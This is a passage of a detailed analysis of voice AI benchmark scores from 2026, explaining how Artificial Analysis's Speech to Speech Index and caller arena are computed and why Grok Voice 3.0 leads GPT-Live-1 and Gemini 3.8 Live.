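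The second judge compares what the participant finally asked for with the record of tool calls. The model must have used the right tool the right number of times, filled in every required field correctly and taken no final action that the caller didn't request. Lookups along the way don't count. The judge can also set a call aside if the record is too incomplete or contradictory to judge.

Under the published rules, the dental call could turn out in several ways:

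| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The model says "you're booked in" but never calls book_slot | Failure |
| The model books the right slot and a second one nobody wanted | Failure |
| The first attempt to book returns an error and the second works | Success |
| The participant forgets to ask for the read-back, but the booking is right | Success |
| The model writes "Mitchel" for a name the caller never spelled, and the booking goes through | Success |
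| The participant insists on an afternoon, though the card allows only mornings | Excluded |
| The transcript stops before the caller accepts a time | Excluded |

The rule about names makes the Arena an easier test than τ-Voice, where wrong names and email addresses caused many of the failures. In the Arena, a misspelt name counts against the model only if the caller spelled it out or the mistake caused the tool call to fail or affect the wrong person. This leniency is reasonable because the judges work from a transcript that may itself contain the misspelling. Still, a high Task Success Rate is weak evidence that a model takes down names accurately.

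Artificial Analysis gives each rate a 95% Wilson interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed calls reasonably well. The interval extends further towards 50% than away from it, so it never goes past 100%, as a simple symmetric margin of error can when a model rarely fails. Grok Voice 2.0's rate of 94.7%, for example, has an interval from 91.5% to 96.8%.

The width of the interval also indicates how many calls were counted. Grok's interval is consistent with about 285 eligible calls, of which 15 failed. The interval for Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, from 66.9% to 85.8%, is consistent with 56 successes in 72 calls.

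### Preference and success in August

The models that callers liked best were often not the ones that did what callers asked. The table shows nine of the 21 entries.

| Model | Preference Elo | Task Success Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1000 | 85.1% |
| Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic | 917 | 57.1% |
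| Grok Voice 2.0 | 908 | 94.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 892 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 799 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 797 | 29.1% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | 77.8% |

Gemini at minimal effort came first for preference, leading Grok Voice 2.0 by 138 points, so about 69% of callers would be expected to prefer it. But it failed about one eligible task in four, while Grok failed about one in 19, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Grok's lead in task success over the next-best model, GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort, is less certain because their intervals overlap.

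In the lower half of the table, Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 Omni models had almost the same Elo, although one completed more than twice as many tasks as the other. Nova 2.0 Sonic ranked sixth for preference, just above Grok, despite failing more than 40% of its tasks.

The test's design is part of the explanation. More than half of the scenarios have no tools, so a model can earn votes in them without risking a failed booking. Even in the dental call, the participant votes straight after hanging up and never sees the appointment diary.

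Speed seems to matter too. Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rose as time to first audio fell, and in the conversations its staff reviewed, popular models tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce fewer audio glitches. Gemini at minimal effort took 0.96 seconds and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54. But there are large exceptions. Gemini at high effort came second for preference despite taking about three seconds, and Grok Voice 2.0 was faster than either version of Gemini. The firm measures these times on hard reasoning questions, so Gemini at high effort may well answer simple questions faster. If it doesn't, callers must have liked something else about it enough to outweigh the delay.

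### Versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the index

Artificial Analysis changed the index twice in August. Version 1.1 kept the three original tests, added the Arena Score, and weighted all four equally. Version 2.0 then replaced Full Duplex Bench with Task Success Rate, and the October ranking uses the average of the resulting four scores. Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, lists December 2026 as the end date for version 2.0.

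The version 1.0 scores in the next table date from June and July, and the version 2.0 scores come from the November leaderboard. The Arena Scores are calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Full Duplex Bench (removed) | Arena Score (added) | Task Success Rate (added) | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 84.1 | 98.4 | 46.4 | 77.8 | 69.5 |
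| Grok Voice 2.0 | 82.9 | 95.1 | 76.9 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 79.1 | 95.7 | 67.8 | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 77.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 69.5 | 74.3 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 56.6 | 72.3 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 64.2 |

The new formula lowered most of the leading scores, because few models did as well in the Arena as they had on Full Duplex Bench. Grok Voice 2.0 lost only 1.6 points, because its Task Success Rate almost matched the score it replaced. Both versions of Gemini gained, mainly because callers liked them. The version at minimal effort rose by 7.6 points, even though it completed only about a quarter of the τ-Voice tasks.

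Half of the total score now came from live calls. Preference and success measure different things, but both come from the same participants and 35 scenarios. If those scenarios happen to suit one model, it could gain on both.

### The fall of Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus

Alibaba released the model on 15 July, along with the smaller Flash version. 智东西's *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that an earlier preview topped Artificial Analysis' rankings in May for speech reasoning (97.6%) and conversational timing (97.8%). It also says that, to make the model good at speaking, reasoning, tool calls and understanding audio, Alibaba transferred the reasoning ability of a large text model into it and used several "teacher" models.

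Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0 model ranked first on the index under the July formula. On 17 August, Alibaba's cloud division made the Qwen-Audio-3.0 series available on two of its platforms. 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026) reported that the series had ranked first in Artificial Analysis' July tables for speech recognition, speech generation and real-time conversation. A week later, the Arena announcement ranked the model last for preference.

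Its index score fell by 14.6 points, from 84.1 to 69.5, although its results on the three original tests did not change. Averaging in an Arena Score of 46.4 would have lowered the index score to about 74.7 under version 1.1. Replacing its 98.4 on Full Duplex Bench with a Task Success Rate of 77.8 lowered it by about five more. Grok Voice 2.0, which had trailed it by 1.2 points in July, now led it by 11.8.

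There was less evidence on Qwen than on most models. In August it had made only 186 appearances, about a quarter as many as its main rivals. But sampling error can't explain a fall this large. Even if its frozen rating were 40 points higher and its success rate were at the top of its interval, Qwen would still score only about 73.

The reason callers disliked it is harder to establish. It was slow to answer, but so was Gemini at high effort. All four of Alibaba's models were among the bottom six for preference, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the quality of their English speech. The one published scenario is in English, so these rankings may be a poor guide to how the models would do with Chinese callers.

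### The case for and against the change

Version 1.0 was getting worse at separating the best models. Qwen had almost full marks on two of the three tests, and other leading models were not far behind. In July, Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) described the same problem across the field, with voice models close to the maximum on many established tests even though regular users still felt that something was off. Hugging Face was introducing a new test, so it had a reason to stress the faults of the old ones, but Qwen's results fit the description well.

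Human callers also hear a slurred price or a harsh, crackling voice, which the simulated customer in τ-Voice misses because it only reads a transcript. Two models that were far apart on τ-Voice had almost the same Task Success Rate in the Arena. OpenAI's GPT Realtime Mini completed 15.1% of the τ-Voice tasks and 79.6% of the eligible Arena tasks, while Grok Voice 1.0 completed 52.1% and 80.7%. Many everyday calls are probably closer to booking a check-up than to Sierra's harder cases, so a business with simple calls could learn more from the Arena.

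But the easier tasks leave top models less room to improve. Grok Voice 2.0 already scored 94.7% on Task Success Rate when the Arena opened, so a later model could gain at most 5.3 points, worth 1.3 points on the index. This component may soon have the same problem as Big Bench Audio.

The loss of Full Duplex Bench matters most to businesses whose callers hesitate, interrupt or talk over the software. Turn-taking can still affect the index, since a caller is likely to vote against a model that keeps interrupting. But each vote reflects the whole conversation, including timing, voice and manner, so a buyer can't tell from an Arena Score which of these lowered it. Participants may also give the models fewer difficult moments than real callers would. For example, a participant reading a member number from a card doesn't have to pause halfway through to look for it.

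Full Duplex Bench, however, was a poor guide to what callers preferred. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had the highest score on it of any model in the Arena but came last for preference. The two versions of Gemini had the lowest scores of the models in the table above but came first and second for preference. Either the test missed the kinds of timing that people notice, or other qualities mattered much more to them. Either way, a third of the index was too much weight to give the test if the aim was to predict which model people would want to talk to.

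The private scenarios are the more serious drawback. Anyone can download Big Bench Audio or run Sierra's public version of τ-Voice to see whether the results look right, but nobody outside Artificial Analysis can do that with the Arena. The firm has published its formulas and the judges' instructions but not the calls, and says it will release examples only with the participants' consent and after removing personal information. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the judges mark calls correctly, or whether the 14 unpublished scenarios with tools suit some models better than others.

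Artificial Analysis's August announcement lists GPT-4o Mini as the language model in the ElevenLabs cascaded system, but its leaderboard notes list Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the recordings and logs were public, readers could look for signs of which is correct.

If Artificial Analysis published everything, a laboratory could practise every scenario, since there are only thirty-five, and secrecy is meant to prevent this. But the secrecy is incomplete, because Artificial Analysis has to send each scenario's instructions and tools to a vendor's servers whenever it tests that vendor's model. A vendor might find the other scenarios by searching its records for prompts resembling the Brightwater Dental example. There is no evidence that any vendor has done so, and testing through accounts that vendors can't trace would make the search harder. Artificial Analysis could also replace some scenarios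 regularly and publish the retired ones with their marked transcripts, so that outsiders could check the old calls without seeing the current test.

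## OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, up to September 2026

The OpenAI and Google models that Grok Voice 3.0 beat in October had been open to developers for only about a month. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking five days later. A voice model usually gives better answers if it reasons for longer, but a caller who hears nothing for five seconds may assume the line has dropped. To avoid this silence, OpenAI has a second model do the reasoning while the first keeps talking, and Google built models that can reason and speak at the same time.

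### How GPT-Live-1 hands over work

On 8 July, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode around GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. According to DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, both models are full duplex and pass harder questions to a reasoning model, which in July was GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that this split also lets it keep connecting the voice model to its newest reasoning models.

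By September, OpenAI's newest text model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's developer announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), names Astra as one possible backend for GPT‑Live‑1. The backend is the text model that does the reasoning and chooses the tool calls, and OpenAI calls handing work to it "delegation". Developers can also use a different OpenAI model or one from another company.

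Suppose Brightwater Dental used GPT-Live-1 for Joanne Mitchell's call. OpenAI advises developers to give the voice model a short prompt about how to talk and when to delegate, and to keep the detailed instructions, business rules and tools with the backend. When Mitchell asks for Tuesday at 9:30, GPT-Live-1 delegates the request and can tell her it is checking. The backend receives the conversation's context and calls check_availability. The clinic's software runs that call and returns the free slots. The backend sends its answer to GPT-Live-1, which puts it into words for Mitchell. If she adds that Wednesday would also do, GPT-Live-1 can hear her and reply while the backend is still working.

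GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's previous speech-to-speech model, both talks to Mitchell and chooses the tools. A developer who switches to GPT-Live-1 therefore has to divide the old prompt between the voice model and the backend, according to OpenAI's migration guide.

In the simpler of two setups, OpenAI runs the backend, sends it the conversation so far and passes its results to the voice model. With "client delegation", the clinic's own software does all this. The software can then check or edit an answer before Mitchell hears it, but it has to infer what she wanted from the transcript because the delegation message doesn't describe the task.

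The division creates new ways to fail. OpenAI warns that transcripts can contain mistakes, so the backend may look up the wrong member number. Interrupting GPT-Live-1 also doesn't stop the backend. If Mitchell changes her mind about Tuesday, the clinic's software has to discard the old request, or the backend may book the appointment anyway. If a reply is lost, the software must also check whether the booking went through before trying again, to avoid making a second appointment.

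### The effect on accuracy and delay

Delegation should help most with long or complicated tasks. In Sierra's τ-Voice tests, voice models did much worse than GPT-5 did in text. Handing tasks to a strong text model should close some of that gap, and it did for GPT-Live-1. With Astra, it completed 74.5% of the τ-Voice tasks, against 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort. Some of the improvement may come from Astra being a stronger model, which delegation lets OpenAI use without building it into the voice model.

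GPT-Live-1 scored 90.1% on Big Bench Audio, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor. Switching the backend from Astra to Sol changed its score by only about one point, so the voice model may be answering many of these short questions without delegating them. Artificial Analysis gives the voice model extra instructions to delegate in τ-Voice 2.0, which entered the index in December. It does not mention any such instructions for Big Bench Audio or for the version of τ-Voice used for the October scores.

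The extra instructions may make the comparison unfair, since the other models get only the shared prompt. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, notes that GPT-Live-1 also talks to a simulated caller that generates its side of the call in real time, while other models get the standard caller. Both the instructions and the caller are Sierra's defaults for GPT-Live. A business would presumably write similar instructions, so the test may well reflect how GPT-Live-1 performs in use, but its rivals are tested under slightly different conditions.

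OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that any delay in processing the audio can become an audible pause, so the system calls the reasoning models separately from the live audio. GPT-Live-1 can therefore start talking before the backend has finished. But Mitchell still has to wait for the backend to check whether Tuesday is free. That wait is usually longer with more reasoning effort, and time to first audio doesn't include it.

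OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench. Such a gain was impossible on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, where GPT-Realtime-2.1 had already scored 95.7% at high effort. GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% on that version with Astra and 97.3% with Sol. OpenAI's evaluations include background speech and remarks to another person, which Artificial Analysis leaves out, so much of the improvement may have come from those cases.

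### Astra at medium effort and Sol at low effort

GPT-Live-1 scored 83.2 on the index with Astra at medium effort and 80.1 with Sol at low effort, both well above the 75.2 that GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored at high effort.

The difference between the two backends comes from τ-Voice, where the version with Astra completed about 42 more of the 278 calls. Artificial Analysis tested each version only once, but a gap of 42 calls is too large to attribute to luck. The version with Sol did slightly better on the live calls, by margins that could easily be chance. Because the two entries differ in both model and effort, their scores don't separate the gain due to Astra from the gain due to longer reasoning.

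Neither version uses GPT-6 Luna, the backend that OpenAI's delegation guide recommends trying first. The guide suggests trying Sol for more complex work, and OpenAI's announcement gives scheduling as an example of a job for Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, a reference page for developers, adds that the backend costs extra, which is another reason to choose a cheaper one. A dental clinic that followed this advice would use a version of GPT-Live-1 that has no index score.

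OpenAI changed backends between tests. It used Astra at medium effort for Sierra's customer service tasks, where it claimed first place, and GPT-6 Terra at low effort for a test of tool use in which the speakers hesitate and correct themselves.

### What Extended Thinking adds to Gemini 3.8 Live

Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026), calls the two models its "most advanced live dialogue models yet". They followed Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google released in March. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that both can run tool calls in the background while continuing the conversation. They can acknowledge a request with short phrases such as "let me check that". They can also understand and speak 97 languages and switch between them mid-conversation.

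The Extended Thinking version is for multi-step problems. According to *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026), developers can control how much it reasons before responding. "High" in the Artificial Analysis entry presumably refers to this setting. Wheatley doesn't mention a separate backend for developers to choose, which GPT-Live-1 has.

Mitchell's booking needs little of this extra reasoning. It would matter more if a customer wanted to change two flights and claim a refund, but the airline's rules allowed only some of those requests. The model would have to read the rules, work out which requests it could grant, and make the changes in the right order. If it started before working this out, it might make a change it couldn't reverse.

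Extended Thinking did much better on this kind of task, completing 68.6% of the τ-Voice tasks compared with the standard model's 30.1%. That difference alone would put it 9.6 points ahead on the index, but its lead is 8.1 points, 82.6 to 74.5, because the standard model did better with human callers. Their November preference ratings imply that about 65% of callers would choose the standard model over Extended Thinking, and the standard model also completed slightly more of the live tasks. It could well be the better choice for a clinic that mostly books check-ups, despite its lower index score.

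### One product name, several scores

Other models' scores also depend heavily on the version tested. The table gives the highest and lowest index scores that Artificial Analysis lists under each of five product names.

| Product name | Highest-scoring version | Lowest-scoring version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | Astra, medium: 83.2 | Sol, low: 80.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking, High: 82.6 | Standard: 74.5 | 8.1 |
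| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High: 75.2 | Minimal: 70.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High: 73.6 | Minimal: 63.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High: 72.0 | Minimal: 64.2 | 7.8 |

The best versions of GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live are 0.6 points apart on the index. Standard Gemini scores 8.1 points below Google's best version, so comparing it with OpenAI's best makes Google look far behind. It even scores slightly below GPT-Realtime-2.1 (at high effort), the OpenAI model that GPT-Live-1 was meant to improve on.

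The two Gemini models are easy to confuse. Blake's summary gives 82.6 as the score of both, although the article itself attributes it to Extended Thinking alone. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) reports that Google uses Extended Thinking in its own apps, including its voice assistant, Gemini Live. A developer who liked the assistant and chose "Gemini 3.8 Live" for a phone line would therefore get a different model.

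The index does not always include a model's default setting. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives low effort as the default for GPT-Realtime-2, but Artificial Analysis lists the model only at minimal, medium and high.

### The September ranking and OpenAI's later score

When Google launched its models on 15 September, Extended Thinking took first place on the index with 82.6. Blake puts GPT-Live-1 with Astra second, at 81.5. Grok Voice 2.0 was also behind Google's model. If it already had the 81.3 that Artificial Analysis listed later, the top three were within 1.3 points.

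By 14 October, when Grok Voice 3.0 came out, OpenAI's score had risen to 83.2, overtaking Google's, which was still 82.6. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Artificial Analysis's methodology explains the increase.

The only source for the 81.5 score is Blake's article, which is not very reliable. It describes Gemini's output as text that needs a separate speech generator, although Artificial Analysis ranks the model as native audio. It also gives no effort level for Astra, so the score could be for a different setting from the one that later scored 83.2. But Wheatley reported on launch day that Google's 82.6 had beaten GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Unless that comparison also used a different setting, OpenAI's score must have been lower in September than in October.

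A formula change is unlikely to be the cause. Artificial Analysis's version history lists no revision of the index between August and December, and a general recalculation of the Arena ratings would probably have changed Google's score too.

The 1.7-point rise on the index more likely came from additional live calls. A rise of that size requires the four component scores to go up by a combined 6.8 points. GPT-Live-1 had been open to developers for only five days when Google launched its models, so Artificial Analysis may have had few live calls to score. A model with the minimum 100 appearances would have had roughly 40 calls with tools, and three more successes among them would raise its Task Success Rate by about seven points. Its preference rating would also have been very uncertain. Alternatively, OpenAI could have improved the voice model or the backend, or Artificial Analysis could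 have replaced its one τ-Voice run with a better one, which would have needed about 19 more completed calls to produce the whole rise.

OpenAI's and Google's scores were always too close to tell which company was ahead. With a single run of 278 calls, GPT-Live-1's τ-Voice score has a margin of error of about five points, or 1.3 points on the index. That is larger than both Google's reported lead of 1.1 points in September and OpenAI's lead of 0.6 in October.

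## Grok Voice 3.0's scores and the size of its lead, October 2026

At its release on 14 October 2026, Grok Voice 3.0 scored 3.7 points above GPT-Live-1 on the index and 4.3 above Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. It beat Google's model on all four components and OpenAI's on three.

| | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
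| Speech to Speech Index | 86.9 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5% | 97.2% | 90.1% | 97.7% |
| τ-Voice | 71.6% | 56.5% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| Preference Elo on release day | 1070 | 1011 | 1048 | 990 |
| Task Success Rate | 94.8% | 94.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Full Duplex Bench (outside the index) | 97.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The τ-Voice scores come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard and the others from SpaceXSI's announcement. SpaceXSI's table does not include τ-Voice, the one component on which Grok trailed OpenAI. Riley reported OpenAI's lead on τ-Voice the same day and described it as narrow.

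The announcement also says that Grok set "a new record for resolving customer support calls". Within the index, Grok Voice 3.0 did set a record on Task Success Rate, passing its predecessor by 0.2 points, but GPT-Live-1 had the highest score on τ-Voice, the component that simulates customer support.

Task Success Rate was the only component on which Grok led every ranked model. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus answered more of the reasoning questions correctly (99.2%), and callers gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort a higher Arena Score (84.7, against Grok's 82.6). Grok came first overall because it was near the top on every component, while Qwen did badly with human callers and that version of Gemini completed only 26.2% of the τ-Voice tasks.

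### Calculating the index by hand

The Elo rating first has to become an Arena Score. For Grok Voice 3.0, the calculation is:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − 1070) / 400)) = 100 / (1 + 0.211) = 82.6

The same formula gives 80.7 for GPT-Live-1, 74.9 for Gemini and 77.1 for Grok Voice 2.0. Averaging the four components then gives the index:

| Model | Calculation | Result | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
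| Grok Voice 3.0 | (98.5 + 71.6 + 82.6 + 94.8) / 4 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 | (90.1 + 74.5 + 80.7 + 87.4) / 4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | (97.7 + 68.6 + 74.9 + 89.1) / 4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | (97.2 + 56.5 + 77.1 + 94.6) / 4 | 81.35 | 81.3 |

The result for Grok Voice 2.0 falls on the border between 81.3 and 81.4, and rounding in the component scores can explain the difference. The ratings in SpaceXSI's table are therefore probably the frozen ones Artificial Analysis uses in the index.

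### Why Grok's Elo later fell but its index score did not

This calculation will give a slightly different answer with a later leaderboard. Artificial Analysis listed Grok Voice 3.0 at 1059 Elo in mid-November and 1053 by late November. Its index score stayed at 86.9 because the index uses the frozen rating.

OpenAI's and Google's ratings also fell, by more than Grok's. The last column of the next table shows what each index score would have been if Artificial Analysis had used the late-November rating.

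| Model | Release-day Elo | Mid-November Elo | Late-November Elo | Index score with late-November Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1070 | 1059 | 1053 | 86.5 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1048 | 1027 | 1013 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 990 | 966 | 960 | 81.7 |

With current ratings, Grok's lead would be 4.2 points over OpenAI instead of 3.7, and 4.8 over Google instead of 4.3. The drop in its Elo therefore doesn't suggest that the October lead was inflated.

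### Grok Voice 2.0's rise from 908 to 1011

The older Grok model's Elo moved much further in the other direction, from 908 on the August leaderboard to 1011 in SpaceXSI's October table. Neither company gives a reason.

Part of the rise probably comes from how Artificial Analysis anchors the scale. It fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000, so if callers start choosing that model less often, the other models' ratings rise instead of its own falling. Sixteen other models, counting Grok Voice 2.0, appear in both the August and mid-November tables, and all of them gained, typically about 44 points. Grok Voice 2.0 gained 83, so the general shift would explain roughly half of its gain.

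Chance may explain some of the rest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena*, the Portuguese edition of the leaderboard, Grok's August rating had a margin of error of 28 points either way. It could have ranked anywhere from sixth to thirteenth for preference.

Because the index freezes its ratings, a shifting scale makes models added at different times harder to compare. If all the ratings drift upwards, a model that Artificial Analysis adds in October gets a higher Arena Score than an equally popular one added in September. Grok Voice 3.0 was the newest of the three leading models, so it might have benefited. But its lead was larger in the late-November ratings, which put all three models on the same scale at the same time.

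### Where the lead came from

A four-point lead on one component adds one point to a model's lead on the index. The table breaks down Grok Voice 3.0's lead over each of the other models by component, in index points.

| Component | Over GPT-Live-1 | Over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Over Grok Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Big Bench Audio) | +2.10 | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| Customer service (τ-Voice) | −0.72 | +0.75 | +3.78 |
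| Preference (Arena Score) | +0.47 | +1.91 | +1.36 |
| Task Success Rate | +1.85 | +1.42 | +0.05 |
| Total | +3.7 | +4.3 | +5.5 |

#### OpenAI

More than half of the lead over OpenAI came from Big Bench Audio, where Grok answered 84 more of the 1,000 questions correctly. The questions are puzzles, and few callers to a business will ask anything like them. If GPT-Live-1 had matched its predecessor's 95.8%, Grok's lead on the index would have been 2.3 points. If GPT-Live-1 answered many of the questions without Astra, its score understates how well the two models can reason together.

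Grok leads in task success, failing 5.2% of the eligible tasks compared with 12.6% for GPT-Live-1. At those rates, out of 100 callers trying to book a check-up or order a pizza, about 5 would have a problem with Grok and about 13 with GPT-Live-1.

The order reversed on the harder simulated calls of τ-Voice, where GPT-Live-1 led by 2.9 points, or about eight of the 278 tasks. τ-Voice is also stricter than the Arena about names and email addresses.

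Callers only slightly preferred Grok to GPT-Live-1. Its 22-point Elo lead means that about 53% of callers would choose it, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

#### Google

Google's Extended Thinking model reasoned almost as well as Grok, and its completion rate on τ-Voice tasks was only three percentage points lower. Most of the 4.3-point gap between them came from human callers' preferences. Preference and task success together account for 3.3 points of the gap, and the Elo difference implies that about 61% of callers would choose Grok.

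Google already had a model that did about as well with people as Grok did. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93.2% of the live tasks, and its index score implies an Arena Score of about 83.0, slightly above Grok's. Its weakness was τ-Voice. A Gemini model with the better of the two versions' results on every component would have scored about 85.6, only 1.3 points behind Grok.

#### Grok Voice 2.0

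Most of Grok Voice 3.0's improvement over its predecessor came from τ-Voice, where its score rose by 15.1 points, or about 42 more completed tasks out of 278. SpaceXSI still trailed OpenAI on that test, but without the gain, Grok Voice 3.0 would have scored 83.1 on the index, a tenth of a point below GPT-Live-1.

Perfect results on τ-Voice would have added 7.1 points to Grok Voice 3.0's October score. A perfect Task Success Rate would have added only 1.3 points, and perfect reasoning only 0.4.

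### Other ways to weight the scores

The weighting decided first place in June, but by October Grok's lead depended on it much less. The next table applies other weightings to the same scores. Each row weights the remaining components equally.

| Weighting | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Live-1 | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, in force in October | 86.9 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
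| Version 1.0, from June | 89.0 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Version 1.1, from August | 87.4 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Version 2.0 without reasoning | 83.0 | 80.9 | 77.5 |
| Version 2.0 without τ-Voice | 92.0 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Version 2.0 without preference | 88.3 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Version 2.0 without task success | 84.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| τ-Voice and preference only | 77.1 | 77.6 | 71.8 |

Grok leads in every row except the last. Artificial Analysis's June formula would have put it 2.5 points ahead of OpenAI, even though that formula includes no data from human callers. Second place is much less stable, since Google passes OpenAI if the index drops either τ-Voice or preference.

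No weighting of the four components can put Google's model ahead of Grok, because Grok beat it on all of them. GPT-Live-1 can overtake Grok because it was 2.9 points better on τ-Voice. For that to happen, the weights have to satisfy this condition:

2.9 × τ-Voice weight > 8.4 × reasoning weight + 7.4 × task success weight + 1.9 × preference weight

τ-Voice has to make up about 67% of the total weight if the other three components share the remainder equally, or about 62% if reasoning has no weight and the other two share the remainder. Few people would choose either weighting for a general index.

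The last row of the table is easier to defend. A company with complicated support calls might decide that spoken puzzles are irrelevant to its work and that the Arena's tasks are too simple to separate good models, and so count only τ-Voice and preference. OpenAI leads by half a point on those two. That is too little to mean much, but the company would have no reason to prefer Grok based on these tests.

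The index also depends on the rating chosen for the imaginary opponent in the Arena Score. Artificial Analysis set it at 800, which all the leading models beat easily, so their Arena Scores are closer together. With an opponent rated 1000, Grok would score 81.2 on the index, GPT-Live-1 77.2 and Gemini 76.0. Grok's lead over OpenAI would hardly change, at 4.0 points, but its lead over Google would grow to 5.2.

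### The margin of error

Artificial Analysis publishes margins of error for Elo ratings and Task Success Rates, but none for the index as a whole. The margins in this section are rough calculations from the published scores, not figures from the firm.

GPT-Live-1's τ-Voice score is the least certain of the inputs, since it rests on a single trial. The model completed about 207 of 278 tasks. If each task is treated as an independent draw, the standard error is:

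√(0.745 × 0.255 / 278) = 2.6 percentage points

The 95% margin for OpenAI's model is 1.96 times its standard error, or about 5.1 points either way. Artificial Analysis lists the models with fewer than three trials, and Grok isn't among them, so its τ-Voice score appears to be an average of three, with a margin of about 3.1 points. The difference between the two models has a margin of about 6 points, twice OpenAI's lead on the test. Another set of trials could easily put Grok ahead.

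The margins of error for the live calls depend on how many calls each model took, and no October figures are available for the three leading models. The next table shows Grok's lead in index points, with the 95% margin of error. It assumes figures like those from August, with 285 eligible calls for each model and an Elo margin of error of 28 points.

| Component | Lead over GPT-Live-1 | Lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
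|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| τ-Voice | −0.7 ± 1.5 | 0.8 ± 1.1 |
| Preference | 0.5 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 1.0 |
| Task success | 1.9 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 1.1 |
| Index | 3.7 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 1.9 |

The margin for the index is smaller than the sum of the component margins because errors in different tests partly cancel out. It is the square root of the sum of the four squared margins. On these assumptions, Grok's lead was between 1.6 and 5.8 points over OpenAI and between 2.4 and 6.1 over Google, so Grok comes first even at the low end of both ranges. The 0.6-point gap between OpenAI and Google is smaller than its margin of about 2.3 points.

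#### If the models took fewer calls

The new models may well have taken far fewer calls than the August ones, since Artificial Analysis needs only 100 appearances to publish a result. But their success rates imply a minimum number of calls. No whole number of successes in 20 or 50 calls gives 94.8%, and the smallest sample that does is 58 calls, with 55 successes. The minimum is 87 calls for GPT-Live-1's 87.4% (76 successes) and 46 calls for Gemini's 89.1% (41 successes).

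Alibaba's two Qwen Audio models had Elo margins of error of about 40 points after fewer than 200 appearances. With samples that small and margins that wide, the margin of error on Grok's lead over either rival grows to about three points. That is close to the 3.7-point lead, but Grok still comes out ahead.

#### If OpenAI's single trial was unlucky

A bad τ-Voice run alone could not have kept OpenAI out of first place. GPT-Live-1 would have needed to score 89.3% on τ-Voice, 14.8 points higher than it did, to close the 3.7-point gap on the index. That increase equals about 41 more completed tasks and is nearly six times the standard error.

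OpenAI's other entry repeated the live calls using the same voice model with Sol as its backend. Its Task Success Rate was 90.9%, compared with 87.4% for the version with Astra, and its index score implies a slightly higher Arena Score of about 81.2. Taking the better of the two results on each component gives GPT-Live-1 a score of about 84.2. Grok would still lead by 2.7 points, even with only one attempt.

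### What the margin leaves out

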